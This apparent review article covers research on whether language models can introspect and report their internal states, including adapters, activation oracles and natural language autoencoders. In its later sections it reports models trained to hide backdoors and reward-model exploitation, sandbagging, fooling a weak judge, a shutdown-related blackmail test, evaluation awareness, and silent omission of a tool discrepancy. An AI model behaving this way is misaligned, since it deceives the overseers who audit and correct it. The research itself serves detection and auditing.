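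Singh and colleagues criticize experiments that use labels derived from a model's activations, and they extend this criticism to a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, models predicted how strongly they held to a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt named Rome instead. Gemma-3-27B predicted this strength with 42% accuracy. A classifier given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict between them, reached 50%. Gemma may have been responding to something as simple as how common the names are.

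Singh and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that current evidence is not enough to show that language models monitor their own states. They do not claim to have shown that models lack the ability.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. If the text is identical in both runs and the only difference is inside the network, a model that reports the difference has reported something internal. Lindsey's definition allows this because it only requires the model to represent some property of the injected thought, such as its being out of place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions, not that models monitor their own states.

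The gaslight result also has a more charitable reading. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably makes the bread direction more active, much as an injection does. A model that correctly registered an unusually strong bread representation would be wrong only about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could make this mistake, but they object that the standard test doesn't require a monitor. For example, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could do well on the test.

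Macar and colleagues ruled out the vector's length as the explanation for which concepts Gemma detects, and the circuit they found combines evidence from many directions. Singh and colleagues treat this work as a first step towards the evidence they want. They would be more persuaded by a signal that responded to many kinds of internal abnormality and that the model also used for other purposes, such as hedging an answer it had reached in an abnormal state. A model that sometimes reports that something is off could still give developers a useful warning, but if it cannot tell an altered activation from a strange prompt, someone has to investigate the cause.

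### The part of its processing that a model can put into words

Injected concepts are artificial, and a useful self-report would cover what a model represents in normal use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues investigated which of its representations a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in activation space. To find these directions, they ask how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would affect the final layer, at that token and at all later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. On any one prompt, the matrix partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so they average it over 1,000 texts. The average matrix J turns an activation h into scores for words:

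word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the network's usual map from final activations to word scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case without J. The top-ranked words are those the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the model as poised to say them.

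When researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was already prominent in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers acknowledge that their method builds in some link between the directions and the model's answers, because they chose the directions for their effect on words.

To test whether other parts of the activation could have the same effect, they made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into two parts: the best approximation they could build from 16 lens directions, and the remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to replace the model's choice with another item. The lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with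 5% for the remainder. The remainder's small effect vanished when they prevented it from changing the lens directions in later layers. An injected-thought experiment gave a similar result, although it measured how highly the model ranked the concept's name, not whether the model noticed an injection.

The lens directions also affect reasoning that never appears in the output, although the method does not guarantee this. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represents "spider" in the lens before answering "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 90 questions with such a hidden step, swapping the lens part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept's representation did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when its effect could not pass through the lens directions.

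Some of a model's processing does not depend on the representations it uses for its reports. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and used the lens to replace its representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model wrote using another representation of the language, which it did not use for its report.

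They compare this arrangement with *global workspace theory*, which holds that the human brain makes a small selection of its contents available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs unnoticed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example of this unnoticed processing, the circuits that adjust your posture as you read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities with the human workspace. One difference is that the brain's workspace depends on signals looping back, whereas the model's operates within one pass through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience, and *J-Space* (2026), an explainer from the AI company Hugging Face, concludes that the result does not settle that question.

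If the finding holds generally, a model can directly report only a small part of what its network represents at any moment. That part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Variance measures how much activations differ, so this figure doesn't tell us what share of the model's processing is reportable. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token, so it will miss some that the model could describe in a phrase.

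A model may also be able to report information that it normally uses without any reportable trace, if someone asks about it. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, it answered correctly, and numbers appeared in the lens while it read the same text.

Reporting the *method* behind an answer may be harder. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model with access to those values could truthfully list its intermediate results. But it might have no access to how it added 4 and 17, and if asked, it could describe the method taught in schools instead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59. An activation verbaliser reads activations from outside, so it would not necessarily have the same limitation.

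## Can a model be trained to explain itself accurately?

Plunkett and colleagues found that models reported their own preferences more accurately after training on correct answers. Li and colleagues applied the same approach to reports of events inside the network, using interpretability methods to get the correct answers.

Their training loss is the usual one for teaching a model to write a given text:

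loss = −(average over questions q of log P(E | q)), where E = T(M, q)

Here M is the target model, T is an interpretability method run on M from outside, and E is the answer T produces. P is the probability the explainer gives to E. If the training works, the explainer can answer new questions about M without anyone running T again.

### Three questions with known answers

In the feature-description task, the explainer receives a direction from the target's residual stream and must describe what kind of input activates it. The correct answers are labels that an automated method had written for SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues held back 1,550 features for testing. They also tested the explainer on two kinds of vector absent from its training data: whole activations, and the difference between the activations for two sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

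In the patching task, the explainer receives a sentence like "Paris is the capital of" and a short list of permitted answers. It also receives an activation from a second sentence and the place where the researchers will insert it. It must predict whether the insertion will change the target's answer, and to what. In the hint task, the explainer receives a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", and must predict what the target would answer without the hint. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right.

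| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching, exact match | Hint removal, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, but it mattered in about two thirds of the test questions. Training corrected most of this error, and it helped Qwen more than Llama. When Llama was the target, Llama explained it better than Qwen did, by 48.6% to 41.7% on patching and 63.8% to 56.7% on hints. One model being better at explaining in general therefore can't account for both results.

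Li and colleagues compared more explainers on feature descriptions. The first score in the table is a judge model's rating of how closely a description matches the existing label. For the other scores, a second model uses the description to predict where in a text the vector will be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with label | Prediction, new features | Prediction, whole activations | Prediction, differences |
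|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
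| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five tries | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The trained explainer did slightly better than the existing labels it had learned from, which score 43.3 on predicting new features. Many of those labels are poor. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but its label describes technical computing terms. The explainer wrote that the feature marks comparisons or contrasts. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, they attributed more of the failures to bad labels than to the explainer. Training on many examples can average out scattered mistakes like the computing label, but an explainer would presumably copy any consistent mistakes in the labelling method.

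Self-explanation also needs few examples, which matters because good labels are expensive. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 54 points for matching labels (71% of its final score), and Qwen3-8B scored about 25 (35% of its final score). Copying the label of the most similar feature scores 58.5 on this measure with all the data. On the three prediction measures, Llama with 0.8% of the data already beats copying with all of it.

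### Self-knowledge or a shared coordinate system?

Li and colleagues treat these results as evidence for privileged access, but the second row of the feature table fits that interpretation poorly. Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same architecture and very similar training, explains Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B does. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 for matching labels, higher than the 43.5 scored by the target's own copy.

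A simpler explanation is that these models share a coordinate system. A network can interpret an activation only if it uses the numbers in the same way as the network that produced them. If the same direction represents "city names" in two models, either one can process the vector almost like a familiar word. Li and colleagues measured how similar each explainer's activations were to the target's on the same text. The similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B and 85% for the Instruct version, but close to zero for Qwen. Explainers with more similar activations generally gave better descriptions.

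Li and colleagues also tested whether better alignment with the target's activations would help a larger model. Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than the target, but its activation vectors are longer, so it needs a matrix to convert the target's vectors into its own format. The large model did badly when this matrix started out random and was trained along with the main task. Li and colleagues then trained the matrix beforehand to turn the target's activations into the 70B model's activations for the same text, which requires no labels. This removed about 83% of the large model's deficit in matching labels, 57% of its deficit on whole activations and 42% on differences. Similarity after this step was only about 21%, so poor alignment may explain some of the remaining deficit.

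The explainer also seems to make little use of information about which layer a vector came from. When the researchers left out the layer number or gave a false one, about three quarters of the words in its descriptions stayed the same. It seems more to be interpreting the vector than retracing its own computation. Training also changes the explainer but not the target model, so the explainer is always describing another network's activation.

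A developer who needs an explainer should still start from a copy of the target model, because the copy already represents information in the same way. But a closely related model may work just as well, and an unrelated one can close much of the gap using unlabelled text. The target's advantage in explaining itself is therefore a weaker kind of privileged access than people have when they notice that they are hungry.

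Shared coordinates explain less of the results on the other two tasks. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation in the patching task, Qwen's exact matches fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's score *with* the activation. So most of Qwen's advantage did not come from reading the activation. Some outcomes are easy to guess from the position of the swap. In the data for Llama, for example, swaps over the word for the new answer always changed the output. For the rest, it helps to know Qwen's normal answer, which Qwen can find by working through the sentence as usual. The hint task involves no activations, and a model can do well on it by answering the question as if the hint were absent. Both advantages may therefore come from self-simulation.

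For these two tasks, the only outside model came from a different family, so nobody knows whether a more closely related model would have matched Qwen here too. The advantage also disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models on a wider range of prompt changes. Barez and colleagues conclude from the evidence as a whole that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

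### Reporting on a computation while it runs

Training can also target a model's report on its own current activations, which comes closer to introspection. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) showed small Llama models ten sentences, injected a concept vector into the activations over one sentence, and trained the models to give that sentence's number. The loss was −log P(correct number | prompt). They varied the injection layer between examples, which worked much better than always injecting at the same layer.

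Accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%, averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Larger models gained less, from 14.4% to 34.7% at 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% at 8 billion. Training the smallest model on random vectors instead of concepts raised its accuracy only to 14.9%.

Hahami and colleagues tested whether the models had learned something general with a task that was not in the training, in which two sentences each contain an injection and the model has to pick the stronger one. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they take as a sign of a general mechanism, but guessing would score 50%. Always choosing the same position would also score 50%, because they ran each pair in both orders. The 30.2% before training means that the model usually picked the weaker injection, and training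 may have removed that tendency without teaching the model to compare strengths. The most favourable combination of layers and strengths gives better evidence, since accuracy there rose from 49.9% to 100%, although picking the best of many settings makes any method look better.

The experiment gives no false-positive rate because every prompt contained an injection and the model could not answer "none". Hahami and colleagues avoided the simpler yes-or-no question because injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions too, as Godet had found with Mistral. Still, a model that always names a sentence would be of little use for detecting whether an injection had occurred.

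### Asking a model what fine-tuning did to it

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often cannot see the data used to fine-tune it, and the model may behave normally until a secret phrase appears. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proposed having the model itself describe how fine-tuning had changed it. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with its own hidden topic. One version mentioned the NBA in its answers, but only when the user's message began with a certain code.

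They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that someone can add to any of these versions. With the adapter in place, each version has to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly:

loss = −(average over versions i of log P(topic i | question)), with P from version i plus the adapter

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100, with a judge model scoring the answers out of 5. The average score for Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, although its training had included no such triggers.

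The adapter failed on other kinds of task, however. A second adapter learned to report the headline behind a set of news stories and scored 4.22 on new headlines. When the two adapters swapped tasks, they scored 1.25 and 1.22. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of 100 right in any of five models. They suspect that a model can recognise a trigger without being able to produce it, much as a website that stores only a scrambled version of your password can check the password but can't reveal it. An auditor would then know that a model has a hidden habit, but not what triggers it. All 100 test versions had a hidden topic, so the score of 4.76 does not measure how often the adapter would invent a topic for a model without one.

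Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the larger Llama 3.3 70B in *Introspection Adapters*, and false reports became a central problem. They used hundreds of fine-tuned versions with much more varied behaviours, including giving dangerous advice and failing on purpose unless the user supplies a password. They also added a round of preference training that taught the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

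The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was correct. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. This scoring suits a method that produces many false reports, since the investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

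A harder case was a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. It reported 16 of its 52 trained or related habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, and such training may elicit no more than a list of habits.

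The false-positive rate of Shenoy and colleagues' adapter is known for one behaviour, deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*. The adapter mentioned sandbagging or something similar in 33.0% of its responses on two models that AISI had trained to sandbag, and in 15.8% on models with other hidden behaviours. If one model in ten sandbags, a single response that mentions sandbagging would raise the probability from 10% to about 19%, which might justify a closer look but not much more. Repeating the question helps only if the errors differ from one response to the next. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of the 70B model for comparison. When they applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported were inventions that resembled the adapter's training examples.

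The adapter seems to draw on information that is already accessible in the models. In Qwen3-14B, adding just one learned vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The paper does not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

### Side effects that nobody planned

Both groups implanted the behaviours they later asked about, but developers often worry about changes that nobody intended. Fine-tuning a model on harmless customer-service conversations, for example, may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. The researchers measured how each model responded to harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and compared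 its responses with those of the model it came from. The adapter had to say whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither.

They also designed an adapter that receives the original weights' output and the change due to fine-tuning as two separate inputs, whereas an ordinary adapter receives only the combined result. The table gives accuracy for models and categories that were both absent from training.

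| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter is the best of these, but on Gemma it barely beats giving the same answer every time. For new categories in models that *were* in the training set, the classifier did slightly better than the new adapter on average. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone show no clear practical advantage for self-report. But adapters can also describe what changed, which a classifier cannot, and both adapters' descriptions were clearly better than those of the untrained models. Accuracy over three answers does not measure how often an adapter raises a false alarm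 about an unchanged model, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

Even when a model can detect that it has broken a rule, training may have taught it to hide the violation, because reporting it could lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a separate message prompts it for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting a violation.

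In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on kinds of task that were not used in training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. It reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, meaning the probability that the model breaks its instructions *and* fails to confess. The share of violations that go unconfessed could be much larger. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI's announcement gives no overall rate for false positives, where the model confesses to a violation that never happened.

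Another experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers became better at fooling the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that an honest account with evidence is easier to produce than a coherent lie that will satisfy a judge. This is plausible when the violation is visible in the answer, but less convincing when the easiest lie is "I followed every instruction", because the judge can penalize that lie only if it finds the violation on its own. A more capable model might also get better at predicting which lies the judge will accept.

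Confessions don't require privileged access either. Anyone could have found the error in the letter by counting, and another model could write the same report from the same conversation. OpenAI found that almost all missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. A stronger reward for honesty would prevent few of these misses, since the model would first have to find the mistake.

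## Can a copy of the model put its activations into words?

A confession is limited to what a model has detected and will report, but reading the model's activations doesn't have this limit. A copy of the model uses the same vector format, so researchers can insert an activation where a word would normally go, as Li and colleagues did, and ask the copy what the word means.

### Asking an untrained copy

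Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe the general method in *Patchscopes*. They save an activation while the target model reads a source text, then insert it into a copy of the model at the question mark of a different prompt, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?". The copy continues the prompt's pattern of repetition by writing out what the inserted activation represents.

One experiment gave the copy activations from successive layers, taken at the last word of "Alexander the Great". The copy's answers referred first to Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. The target apparently starts from the word "Great" and takes several layers to identify which name it belongs to.

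The copy never sees the source text, so it cannot take its description from there. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information. If an activation represented only "Paris", the copy might describe it as the capital of France, even if the target had not used that fact.

In *SelfIE*, a similar method from the same year, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) insert the activation into a request to repeat or summarise a message. They also score each word of the answer by how much it depends on the activation:

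relevance = P(word | words so far, activation inserted) − P(word | words so far, no activation)

Suppose the copy writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the activation represented only the mountain, "tourist attraction" would score near zero, because those words would be about as likely after "Mount Everest" without the activation as with it. In a test on text-based games, the copy had to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 labelled examples.

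These untrained methods are fragile because an activation from a middle layer doesn't look like the vectors a model normally receives at its input. Researchers multiply the activation by some number before inserting it, but the best number differs from one activation to the next, and a poor choice can produce a fluent description of nothing in particular. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the model unchanged and trained only a small conversion step:

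inserted vector = α × activation + b

For Llama-3.1-8B, this step has 4,097 trainable numbers, one for α and 4,096 for b. In a test on activations for Wikipedia topics, the topic closest to the copy's description was the right one 1.3% of the time without training and 79.4% with it. A full matrix in place of α raised the figure to 93.7%.

On a different task, labelling SAE features, the vector b alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the loss on examples held out from training. Since b is the same for every activation, it carries no information about any particular activation, and some of the improvement may come from learning how labels are usually worded. But on the Wikipedia test the copy has to tell thousands of topics apart, which b cannot do. The copy must therefore have already been able to read much of the information once the activation was in a suitable form.

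### Training a copy to answer questions

To train the copy itself, developers need activations whose content they know. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) obtained these by giving the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary conversation. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the target to use the target's activations to answer the questions.

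Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two other kinds of training data, for a total of about a million examples. One consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to predict up to 20 words or word fragments that came before or after it. This needs no labels, so any text will do. To avoid the problem of scale, they adjust each activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at that position and add the two:

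new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

In one test, the oracles read activations from models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. In another test, the models had been fine-tuned on facts about invented people and were given only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". When asked about the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations.

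An oracle that is right one time in seven is hard to use, though, because it answers confidently even when it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague and invented answers among the method's main problems, and proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on a model with a secret can give the oracle blind spots for particular concepts.

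Readers also can't see which part of the activation an oracle's answer came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research lab Transluce, addresses this with a two-part system. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 that match best. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, receives these "concepts" and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it picks have to be useful in general. Huang and colleagues first trained both parts to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the concepts, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user.

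In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers it couldn't give unaided and supplied the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a clever method for computing primes instead. The decoder's output mentioned the shortcut more often, although the decoder did best when the researchers removed the encoder and gave it the whole activation.

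Researchers can partly check the decoder's surprising answers against the concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This is weak support, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for the decoder's answers about Llama's mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had also corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

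### From activation to text and back

All these trained methods need questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn to describe. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which need no such answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. They minimise the reconstruction error:

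loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a text that the verbaliser writes from h

Here h is the target's activation, scaled to length 1, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × (the cosine of the angle between them), so it is zero when they point the same way.

One of their examples uses an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 as the model writes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They save the activation at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line, and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets, which describe a playful verse that will probably end in "rabbit". The reconstructor, a copy of Claude cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads the snippets. A learned conversion then turns the reconstructor's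 last activation into a guess at the original activation.

Suppose the verbaliser writes two descriptions of this activation, and the reconstructions have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the original, giving errors of 0.2 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts like the first, while ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring both reconstructions closer to the original. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and the error cannot be traced back directly through that choice.

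Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average error were 0.2 and always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, the fraction would be 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. Anthropic's NLAs reached 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the target, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's wording close to this style. Because the verbaliser starts out imitating another model's guesses, there is one reason to be wary when its descriptions sound plausible.

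### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude

To check whether the description of the couplet reflected a real plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in it. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But an activation that contains the idea of a mouse might make the word more likely anywhere, so this is limited evidence of a plan.

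A second experiment avoids that problem. Claude's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description of Claude's activation to say that even numbers were penalised, and changed the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no instruction about which number to choose, so it seems to have changed something that Claude's choice depended on. The behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

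NLAs have also suggested explanations that other methods then confirmed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before a possible trigger, the word "vodka" in the user's message. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

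In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that result, and a trace of the features involved supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so they concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

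### Does Claude suspect a test?

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

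To measure such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this procedure flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding, where Claude never voiced a suspicion, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Even rare errors could add up to a high rate when each transcript has 50 descriptions, but the same procedure flagged fewer than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

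As expected, the rate also rose when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But in the blackmail test, the NLA detected *less* awareness than Claude expressed openly, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to find the relevant passage in a long response. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested.

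In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. It could represent that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, and making the prompt more realistic would weaken that state too. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because the added vector came from a prompt that told Claude it was being tested. The experiment shows that the descriptions respond to the idea of a test, but not that Claude believed it was being tested in the original transcripts.

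### Investigating a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the target and inspect its internals. The agent succeeded if it established that the target had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the target had strange habits.

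Agents without access to the target's training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to display a habit and then found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models.

To get this result, the NLA had to read a layer just before the middle of the network. One trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that supply it. NLAs did not help agents find many more habits, and agents that could search the documents about the Oxford study did well without them. An investigator would therefore gain most from an NLA when the training data is unavailable or does not reveal the cause.

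### How a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that reconstruction only tests whether a text *identifies* an activation, not whether the description is correct. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "a poem about the sea" when the target model was planning a rhyme for "grab it", and the reconstructor learned to match those words to that activation. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) approaches the same problem through emergent communication, the study of how models trained together develop a shared code.

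Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry most of the information. These tests rule out many arbitrary codes, but a phrase such as "a poem about the sea" could survive translation even if it didn't accurately describe the activations.

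False statements are common. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The researchers found that statements about a text's general theme were more often true than those about details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, removing a true statement harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. However, the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can verify, and the error rate for claims about what the model was thinking is unknown.

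In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide direct evidence that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tracked their performance on several tasks, where all the scores improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less helpful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace this information with details that are more useful for reconstruction.

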